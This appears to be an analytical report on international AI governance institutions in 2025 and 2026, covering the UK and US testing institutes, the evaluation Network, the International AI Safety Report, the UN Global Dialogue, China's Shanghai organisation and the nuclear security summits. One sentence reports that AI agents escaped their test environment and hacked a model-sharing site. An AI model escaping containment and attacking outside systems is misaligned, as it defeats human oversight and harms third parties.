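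Regulators have different enforcement powers under the two systems. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and a developer that doesn't sign the Code has to prove its compliance with the Act some other way. Meta signed the Seoul commitments but declined to sign the Code, and it is still subject to the Act. The European Commission promised to be lenient with signatories for the first year and to enforce the rules with fines from 2 August 2026. It can also demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU can therefore object that a developer's framework is inadequate.

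In California the main offence is breaking one's own framework, which gives developers a reason to write cautiously. A developer can violate a promise to pause but not a statement that it "may consider" pausing, so the vague language that lowered the SaferAI scores also offers legal protection. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

Anthropic seems to treat its legal and voluntary commitments differently. In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues judged the new framework less comprehensive and scored the voluntary policy instead. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

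The laws may still apply to some of the companies that ignored the Seoul deadline. Mistral has signed the EU Code, so if it has a model that falls under the rules on systemic risk, it must give the AI Office the kind of document it promised in 2024. It may already have done so, but no such document was public by June 2026.

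## Which institutions outlived the summit that announced them?

Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest survivor among the bodies governments announced at the AI summits. It has its own budget and more than a hundred technical experts, and it has worked under three prime ministers. The American institute, which Kamala Harris announced in the week of the Bletchley summit, still exists but has stopped publishing its research. The foundation France launched in Paris has begun spending its money, but slowly, and the platforms India launched in New Delhi have produced little so far.

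### Four tests of a lasting institution

A host always wants something to announce, so a launch is weak evidence that anything will last. Four questions give better evidence:

- Does the institution have money and staff of its own?
- Has it produced work since another country took over the summits?
- Has it survived a change of government in the country that pays for it?
- Does anyone outside the founding country belong to it or use its work?

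| | Money and staff | Work since the next host took over | Change of government | Members or users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | About $80 million a year, over 100 technical experts | Yes | Survived one election and two new prime ministers | Yes |
| American centre | $10 million a year, no permanent head | Yes, but it no longer publishes | Survived, with two new names | Yes, through the Network |
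| The Network | None of its own; members lend staff | Yes, first guidance in July 2026 | Survived several | Ten members |
| International AI Safety Report | British secretariat, outside authors | Yes, editions in 2025 and 2026 | Survived Britain's | About 30 governments nominate experts |
| Current AI (Paris) | Over $400 million committed, $3.2 million in first grants | Yes, since 2026 | Not yet tested | Funders and grantees in several countries |
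| New Delhi platforms | None announced | Too early | Too early | Ninety countries endorsed the text; use unknown |

A body could pass every test by issuing one uninformative report a year, so surviving doesn't show that it is useful. The tests also don't show what the summit added, because some of these bodies existed before it.

### The British institute

Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute a few days before the Bletchley summit, but it was a new name for the frontier AI taskforce his government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. Britain would probably have had a team like this without the summit, but the summit helped make the temporary taskforce permanent and made it known to other governments.

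The American centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of what the British institute gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so the British budget must be around $80 million. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is roughly two years' spending at the present rate, though the Treasury didn't say there how many years the money has to cover. The promise came just before a budget, so the money can't yet be counted as spent.

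Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet. In a speech that October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the institute would take a significant role in shaping technical standards during Britain's G20 presidency.

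The AI Security Institute's leaders have changed more often than its work. It had an interim director in December 2025. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs in September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the institute had two directors, Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete. De Zoete led the work on the Bletchley summit for a Conservative prime minister and is now a director under a Labour one, which suggests that neither party sees the institute as the other's project.

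The two directors wrote to Burnham at the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and he cited the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham used the letter to argue for a G20 agreement in 2027.

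A prime minister who quotes his own testers in public gives them some protection, because closing the institute afterwards would be embarrassing. But the institute still only advises and can't stop a release, and its access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the companies.

As part of the October package, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute, which tests both companies' models, won't receive the credits, but the government that funds it now has another reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

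### The American centre

The American institute is part of the standards agency NIST, in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration kept it and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September and hosted the other governments' institutes in San Diego in December.

By October 2026 it had a second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This change is probably weaker evidence about its purpose than the removal of "safety" was, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable extending the term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles.

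The centre's real trouble began in April 2026, when a new director lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, has doubled as acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

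Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the US testing centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly asked both men in April to help manage the centre. ABC News, citing two unnamed former officials, describes a looser arrangement in which staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. Under either account, Kratsios, who told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, now helps to run the American member of the main international group of testers.

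People who follow the centre disagree about whether this is bad for it. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings the technology industry dislikes. Others think that such a small unit will get more attention, and perhaps more money, if it is close to the president. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the change was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre also has a role in the administration's plans to test models before release, so the government may be using it more than before.

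ABC News compares the centre with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. An AI testing centre that does not publish its results can still help the president make decisions, but it does not help a Kenyan regulator or a British hospital choosing a model, for whom the publications were most of its value. The centre has therefore survived as an arm of the government but, for now, failed as a public institution.

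Some in Congress want to make the centre permanent. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but its present problem is its silence, which a law might not fix.

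### Ten members and no office

The leaders who met in Seoul in May 2024 said they wanted their AI safety institutes to cooperate, and six months later the institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Kenya had endorsed the Seoul leaders' texts. Germany and Italy had also endorsed them but are represented only through the EU.

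Some members had no institute when they signed up to the idea, and they tended to create one around the time of a meeting. Canada opened its institute days before the San Francisco launch, and France announced its own, INESIA, about ten days before the Paris summit. Australia announced one only in November 2025, a year after it had joined the Network. Belonging to a group of institutes without having one is slightly awkward for a government, so the creation of these institutes may be the best evidence that the Network had an effect.

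The early work consisted of joint testing exercises. In the first, at the founding meeting, members ran the same tests on one of Meta's open models to see whether their results agreed. In the second, they tested two open models in ten languages and found the protections against harmful requests somewhat weaker outside English. The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to judge whether a model was safe to release.

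In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex promptly reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* uses "safety" only in the old name, and in it the AI minister speaks of trust. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, while Canada's and Singapore's have kept it.

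The new name is a fair description of what the members were already doing, and nothing in the published work suggests that they dropped any project because of it. The reason for the work may have changed, though. Press releases now justify testing as a way to build the trust needed for adoption, much as the summit declarations do.

Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same meeting. The United States, which had chaired the group at its launch, has not left, but NIST (2026) promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. It had some success. The Network's guidance builds on a NIST document about automated testing, and NIST pointed out that the consensus in San Diego reflected much of the centre's own work.

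The members agreed on modest practices. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points, the first of which begins, "Evaluations should be done for a reason." Testers should also publish their methods so that others can repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings so that an official can understand them. This is shallow by the standard that Downs and colleagues applied to treaties, since a competent laboratory would do most of it unprompted. But governments are new to this work, and an official can't compare results from two laboratories unless both have written down what they did.

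The members did not agree on whether a test should be based on a theory of how harm would occur, what testers should do first when money is short, which details they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

Nobody had to settle these before the group could go on. Around the time the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, three members each published a paper on one of the questions, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) recounts:

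- Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, including how to build realistic test environments and when to let people, fixed rules or another model do the grading.
- Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards, or that would let developers train on the test questions.
- France advised testers with little time to ask first what decision the result will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

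When governments disagree about a paragraph in a summit declaration, the host usually weakens or removes it. The Network instead published the disagreement and let members respond to it under their own names.

The Seoul meeting also marked the completion of the group's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the new initials NAAIMES. It is for outside organisations that test models, and covers choosing the right test, making results comparable, keeping records, finding errors, and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Elicitation matters because a tester who gives a model one attempt and a bare instruction may conclude that it can't do something it would do easily with a few attempts and some tools. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

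China isn't a member of the Network and took no part in the Seoul leaders' session from which it grew. Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the Paris summit in February 2025. It isn't clear whether Beijing has ever asked to join the Network, or how the American government would have answered. The summits produced the Network, but India, which hosted the last one, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which will host the next two, aren't members either. Chinese institutions can read the Network's published guidance but have no part in writing it, although Chinese companies build many of the strongest open models.

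### A report that governments don't have to approve

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. The number of contributing experts rose from 75 to 96 and then to more than 100.

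Britain commissions the report and provides the secretariat, which works within the AI Security Institute. Bengio and a small group of lead writers recruit the authors, most of them academics, who summarise existing research and do no experiments of their own. An advisory panel then comments on the drafts. For the 2025 edition, thirty governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a panel member, and companies and campaign groups also commented. The writers decide what to change in response.

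Governments don't approve Bengio's report, so they aren't bound by its conclusions and can't block them. By contrast, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has governments approve the summary of its reports line by line, which gives the summary great authority but takes days of negotiation. The United States reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition of Bengio's report after backing the previous one, but the report still appeared in time for the summit. China nominated an expert to the report's expert panel for the 2025 edition, so the report reaches further than the Network.

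The main weakness of the International AI Safety Report is that it is slow. OpenAI announced strong results for its o3 model after the 2025 edition was written, and Bengio had to add a note about them at the front. He and his colleagues published two shorter updates that October and November. A yearly survey of a field that changes by the month will always be somewhat out of date, and ministers reading it at a summit should be more cautious about its statements on what models can't do than about its account of the risks.

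The experts who advised California's governor on frontier AI borrowed the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic harm, and the legislature cited those experts in SB 53. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter for people who test models for a living, introduced the report as an authoritative source. Governments that changed a policy because of the report are much harder to find. It is probably most useful to officials in countries without a testing institute, who would otherwise depend on what companies tell them, although the UN has since created a scientific panel that may serve the same readers.

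### Current AI: $400 million announced, $3.2 million granted

France launched Current AI at the Paris summit to fund AI that serves the public and that anyone can use. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) called it "a $400 million investment" by the French government, other governments, charitable foundations and companies, including Google and Salesforce. Fortune (2025) called the same sum an "initial endowment" and reported a goal of $2.5 billion within five years.

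An endowment is money that a foundation already has, but in mid-2026 The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* described the sum as commitments, which are promises to pay. It put the total at just over $400 million, including €100 million from France. The total had hardly changed in almost a year and a half, and was about 16% of the five-year goal with more than a quarter of the time gone. None of the three accounts reports how much the funders have paid in.

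About sixteen months after its launch, the foundation made its first grants, a total of $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. That was less than 1% of the commitments. One project is collecting data for more than fifty African languages, and another is building tools that work offline and keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory. The chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says the size of the sum is the wrong measure. She has a point about the languages, because a modest dataset can matter a lot where none exists, but the founders emphasised the sum when they announced the project.

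Current AI also spends money on projects other than its grants. It worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In Geneva it launched Alpha Chat, an open chatbot that ten organisations built together in seven weeks, with one supplying the model and another the computing power. It has also agreed to build shared open tools with Sakana AI, a Japanese company. It is not yet clear whether many people use any of this, and companies already give away capable models for free.

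The foundation does better when judged by its work since the host moved on, because nearly all of its visible output dates from 2026. But it has not yet been tested by a change of president in France, its founding country. Emmanuel Macron can't stand again in the election of spring 2027, and his successor may care less about a project that Macron announced. That would be a risk for the foundation if it still depended on instalments committed by a government, rather than on an endowment it had already received.

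### The New Delhi platforms

Besides the Trusted AI Commons and the voluntary charter on access to AI resources, India's declaration took note of two other platforms. One, the Global AI Impact Commons, is for sharing applications that have worked in one country so that others can copy them. The other would connect institutions that use AI in scientific research.

None of them seems to have announced a budget, a staff or a first product of any size since February. Current AI also had little to show after ten months, and the lack of announcements is weaker evidence of failure here than it would be for Current AI, because an Indian ministry could be running a platform quietly with its existing staff. India could fund the platforms from its national AI programme, which has more than a billion dollars over five years, though it has not publicly set any of that aside for them.

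The platform's design is a greater worry than the delay, because its usefulness depends on what people contribute and the declaration obliges nobody to contribute. The host can make up for this by paying a few people to find the material, check that it works and keep it current. Without them, a platform of this kind tends to become a web page with links to things that already existed, even with ninety endorsing countries.

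### What keeps an institution going

National budgets pay for the staff behind the British institute, the Network and the International AI Safety Report, and their work is technical, so it can go ahead when governments disagree. The British institute can run tests without US consent, and Bengio's team doesn't need anyone's approval to publish the report.

The clearest failure from the summits was that the Seoul ministers never produced shared risk thresholds. No office had the job of writing them, and no country could have produced shared thresholds alone.

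The American centre is a harder case because it is in trouble despite having a budget line and technical work. This is partly because its budget is an eighth of the British institute's, which makes it more dependent on a few senior people, so losing two directors in four months did more damage. Its funding also didn't protect it from the White House. The British institute's directors can write a letter that the prime minister quotes to Parliament, while the American centre's reports have stopped. A steady budget keeps testers employed, but the government of the day determines whether anyone else learns what they find.

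The budget may also be more a symptom of a government's interest than a cause of an institute's survival. Governments pay for what they already care about, and Britain was funding its taskforce months before its summit. On this view, the summits gave the institutes little more than a name and a date. Australia is evidence against the strongest version of that argument, since it joined a group of institutes before setting up its own.

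The three surviving institutions are also less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Britain pays for the institute, coordinates the Network and houses the report's secretariat, so one round of British budget cuts could harm all three. The Network would probably be the least affected, because Singapore, Canada and France have their own institutes and are already writing its papers. The report would need another government willing to pay for a secretariat without interfering in the authors' work.

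## Do other forums get more from the states that attend?

The Nuclear Security Summits, which Barack Obama began in 2010, got more from the states that attended than the AI summits have. Governments arrived with their own promises, such as shipping out a stock of bomb-grade uranium by a given date, and kept most of them. No AI forum has matched that. The UN's Global Dialogue draws far more governments than any AI summit but has not yet asked them to agree on anything. China's new organisation in Shanghai asks states to sign a treaty, but none of the first 37 signatories belongs to the G7 or the EU.

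| Forum | Who may come | Who sets the agenda | What it produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | The host | A declaration, plus promises by companies | The next host decides |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states, and outsiders who register | A General Assembly resolution, then two co-chairs | A summary by the co-chairs; a separate panel reports on the science | New York, May 2027; no session after that has a mandate |
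| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any state that joins the agreement | A council of members | Training and technical cooperation, mostly still to come | More ratifications |
| G7 and OECD (Hiroshima process) | The G7, plus guests of the presidency | The presidency | A code of conduct and reports by companies | Companies update their reports |
| Nuclear Security Summits | 47 to 53 invited countries | The host and the sherpas | A communiqué, plus pledges by single states and small groups | Ended in 2016 |

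### The UN's first Global Dialogue

Governments agreed to create the Dialogue in September 2024, and the General Assembly set its rules in August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it and grouped the themes in the Assembly's resolution into four clusters: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Switzerland provided the city but had far less power over the subject than a summit host has.

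Sources disagree about attendance at the UN Global Dialogue, as they do for the AI summits. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, reports 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, and FES Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports around 4,000 from more than 170 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* attributes a much lower count to the co-chairs, 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The figure of 163 is the best guide to how many governments attended because it counts delegations, while the others may include countries represented only by a company or a campaigner.

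About five sixths of the UN's members attended its dialogue, compared with about a hundred countries at the New Delhi summit. But New Delhi had about as many ministers and far more leaders. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page featured only one head of government, Luc Frieden of Luxembourg.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the office that Michael Kratsios runs, to the first UN Global AI Dialogue, whereas Kratsios himself had gone to New Delhi. G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* summarises her speech, in which she urged governments to use AI actively and to treat industry as a full partner. Two months later Kratsios told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China argued the opposite, according to the Center on International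 Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States objects to where the talks might lead, but its officials have so far continued to attend.

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence": AI is promising if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment; developers and governments should respect human rights, and protect children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system; and nobody can govern AI alone. Probably no government would object to any of this, and none had to sign it, since the summary is the co-chairs' own account. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) had hoped in January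 for an "action-orientated" process, and the first round fell far short of that.

Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star*, by a member of the human rights group WITNESS, complains instead that some major frontier developers were missing and that the organisers consulted outsiders without sharing power with them. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, did speak, but the AI summits have been better at getting the heads of the leading laboratories to attend, which matters if the purpose is to change what those laboratories do.

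### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created a scientific panel alongside the Dialogue, with forty members from all five UN regions and Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The co-chairs presented a preliminary report in Geneva after three months' work. Its general warning was that safeguards are falling behind what AI systems can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

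Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) pick out more specific findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The length of software task AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, and reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel makes no policy recommendations because its co-chairs think recommendations would politicise the evidence.

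The report overlaps a good deal with the International AI Safety Report, and the two have the same chair. The panel's advantage is that its mandate requires it to present its findings at every Dialogue, so governments with no connection to the summits will hear them from a body they created. The panel can also work faster than a yearly survey. By the time the General Assembly opened in September, it had published a brief on how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

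The mandates of the panel and the Dialogue don't match, though. According to Tanner and colleagues' account of a closed discussion in July, the panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue may meet only once more.

### Why universal membership slows agreement

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the UN gets its legitimacy from including everyone on formally equal terms, but this inclusiveness makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

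The simplest reason is that a summit host can publish its text without the endorsement of governments that dislike it. The General Assembly could also outvote a minority, but a text that the United States had voted against would not be a "common understanding" on AI, so the co-chairs have to look for wording that every government will tolerate. This is almost a pure case of Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme, which holds that when agreement must be unanimous, the least enthusiastic party limits what is agreed.

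The range of views is also wider. In their EJIL: Talk! post, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns compared the statements governments made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to rest on international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. Blocs make these differences harder to resolve, because once a hundred governments have agreed on a position, their spokesperson has little room to make concessions on the spot.

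Governments were also the only group to rank capacity building first in the roughly 1,500 written submissions before the session. Most other groups put safety first.

Unlike a summit host, the UN also doesn't control the guest list, so its co-chairs can't threaten to exclude anyone or offer an invitation as a reward.

Agreement looks most likely on access to AI. The EJIL: Talk! post calls it the one recurring theme that could deliver commitments, and it's the theme on which the largest powers are already making offers, the United States through its export programme and China through Shanghai. They will still disagree about whose equipment other states should get access to.

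The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder than the first because its co-chairs are supposed to produce a text, while the first co-chairs could just describe disagreement. The General Assembly's president named the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs in October. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), their mandate is to get governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. They start from a summary that records continuing differences over the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

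### Who joined the Shanghai organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. No country had formally announced that it would join before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). At the ceremony, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. The foreign minister signed for China, and deputy prime ministers attended from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*).

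Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, but diplomats already posted to Beijing represented the other six, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37:

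- Sixteen in Asia: Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia (which SESEC counts as Asian), Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam
- Thirteen in Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia
- Five in Latin America and the Caribbean: Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela
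- Three in Europe: Belarus, Georgia and Serbia

India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Nigeria and Mexico did not sign, and neither did any Western government. Some of them had representatives at the conference around the ceremony. It drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of those who attended did not sign.

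SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's population. The share is about two fifths on ordinary population figures, and China alone has more than two fifths of the members' combined population. Speakers in the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wrongly said there were few African members. Ten of the original 29 were African, and there are now thirteen, one more than the number of African states that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

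### What the Shanghai agreement obliges members to do

Formally, this treaty is stronger than any summit declaration, because states have to ratify it and it creates an intergovernmental organisation with a decision-making council and a secretariat to carry out the council's decisions. Its binding terms seem to be mostly about the organisation itself. SESEC's description covers the organisation's aims and organs, the possibility of observer status and three priorities: building capacity, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. It mentions no duty to test a model, report an incident or adopt a particular standard. A treaty can be as shallow as a declaration, in Downs and colleagues' sense, and this one probably requires its members to do very little that they weren't already willing to do.

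Xinhua announced the organisation in July as the first of its kind in the world. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify (EconoTimes, in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). China's legislature voted on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Nearly four months after the announcement, the organisation had one ratification and was still preparing for full operation.

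President Xi made most of the offers in a speech the day after the signing. Over five years China will provide 5,000 training places for developing countries (1,000 a year), set up AI application centres with regional groupings, and help 30 countries deploy its "Mazu" weather-warning system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). None of these offers seems to depend on membership. The regional groupings include the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and many of their members, including Nigeria and Singapore, had not signed.

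That makes the reasons for joining look political. Signing pleases Beijing and gives a government a vote in a body where no Western state has one, along with some claim to be heard on whatever standards the organisation later promotes. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese-led standards. Speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report were more critical. They thought the organisation was closer to an exercise in optics and that China helps other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. They may be right for now, but a permanent secretariat with Chinese money could matter in ten years in a way that the AI summits' declarations won't.

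### The G7's code and the companies that report on it

The G7, a much smaller group, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its eleven actions range from testing models before release to labelling AI-generated content. To follow up on the code, the G7 asked the OECD to design a questionnaire that companies could answer publicly.

The OECD opened this reporting framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Thirteen companies had pledged to fill it in, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers had not. The OECD's first analysis, that September, covered twenty organisations, including several small firms that don't build anything near the frontier.

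The answers varied in quality. The OECD found that organisations described broadly similar ways of assessing risk, including attacks on their own systems, but that the largest technology companies gave more technical detail. Tools for marking AI-generated content were largely confined to those companies. The deeper problem is that companies write the answers themselves, and nobody scores them or checks them against what the companies do. A reader can therefore learn that a developer has a testing team but not whether the team has ever delayed a release.

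Still, companies in the Hiroshima process answer the same questions and are meant to update their answers, which the Seoul commitments don't provide for. This is close to the regular reporting that Wang and colleagues recommended. The Seoul text has firmer content, and a company could in principle report on it through the G7's form.

Political interest in the process has weakened more than the process itself. Officials updated the framework in May 2026 around a meeting of G7 digital ministers, adding data sources and encouraging the use of the OECD's categories for AI incidents. A month later the leaders met at Évian and adopted nine declarations, but their texts did not mention the framework. Their agreements on AI were narrower than most summit language but more concrete. For example, they wanted chatbots to suit the age of the child using them, and coordinated action against AI-generated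 images of child abuse. Seven governments with similar laws can agree on that much in three days, but nobody outside the group, apart from a few invited partners, has had any say.

### What the nuclear summits delivered

The Nuclear Security Summits looked much like the AI summits. Obama invited 47 countries to Washington in April 2010 to discuss keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Larger meetings followed in Seoul in 2012 and The Hague in 2014, and the last was in Washington in 2016. The summits had no treaty, permanent secretariat or membership, and sherpas negotiated a non-binding communiqué that everyone could accept.

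The difference was that governments brought promises that no other country had to agree to. Diplomats called a promise by one country a "house gift" and a promise by a group a "gift basket". At the first summit, about thirty countries made more than sixty such promises. Shortly before the second, the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, counted around 80% of them as complete.

Ukraine promised in 2010 to get rid of all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last shipment left days before the leaders met in Seoul. Japan promised at The Hague to send away the plutonium and enriched uranium from a research facility, and did so before the 2016 meeting. At The Hague, 35 of the 53 governments also committed to writing international nuclear security guidance into their own rules and accepting outside reviews. They submitted the text to the International Atomic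 Energy Agency so that others could join, and China and India later did.

The invitation was sometimes part of the bargain. Belarus, which had not attended the first summit, agreed in December 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the United States welcomed the prospect of its attending the second. The following summer Belarus suspended the deal in response to American sanctions.

Quite a lot of this would probably have happened without the summits. The United States had been helping countries remove bomb-grade uranium for years and paid for many of the shipments, and Chile sent off its last stock a few weeks before the first summit opened. Governments also chose their own promises, so they could pick things they were about to do anyway, which inflates the completion rate. But several countries finished within days or weeks of the next meeting, which is hard to explain unless the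 meeting was their deadline. AI companies also seem to have treated the Paris summit as a deadline for their safety frameworks.

The summits ended in 2016. Russia stayed away from the last one, and Obama left office nine months later. That summit gave action plans to five bodies, including the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol, and a contact group of officials went on meeting. These groups kept some of the work going but could not make up for the loss of the leaders' involvement. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which scores countries on nuclear security, found that improvement had slowed markedly, and in 2023 it found that conditions in many countries had got worse. At the Atomic Energy Agency's 2024 ministerial conference on nuclear security, governments could not agree on a declaration. Russia's war against Ukraine explains part of this, so the end of the summits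 is not the whole explanation.

The summits' lasting results were those that did not need another meeting. Uranium that has left a country generally does not return. In 2005, governments adopted a stronger version of the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. It came into force in May 2016, a few weeks after the last summit, and still binds its members.

Governments can make fewer promises of this kind about AI. A government giving up nuclear material can count the kilograms and photograph the aircraft that takes it away, and nearly every state already agreed that terrorists should not have it. AI has no equally simple object to hand over. AI summits could more easily copy the practice of letting small groups of states go further than the rest. A dozen governments could arrive in Geneva with a promise to report AI incidents to one another in a common format by a fixed date, without needing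 anyone else's approval.

### Do these forums compete with the AI summits?

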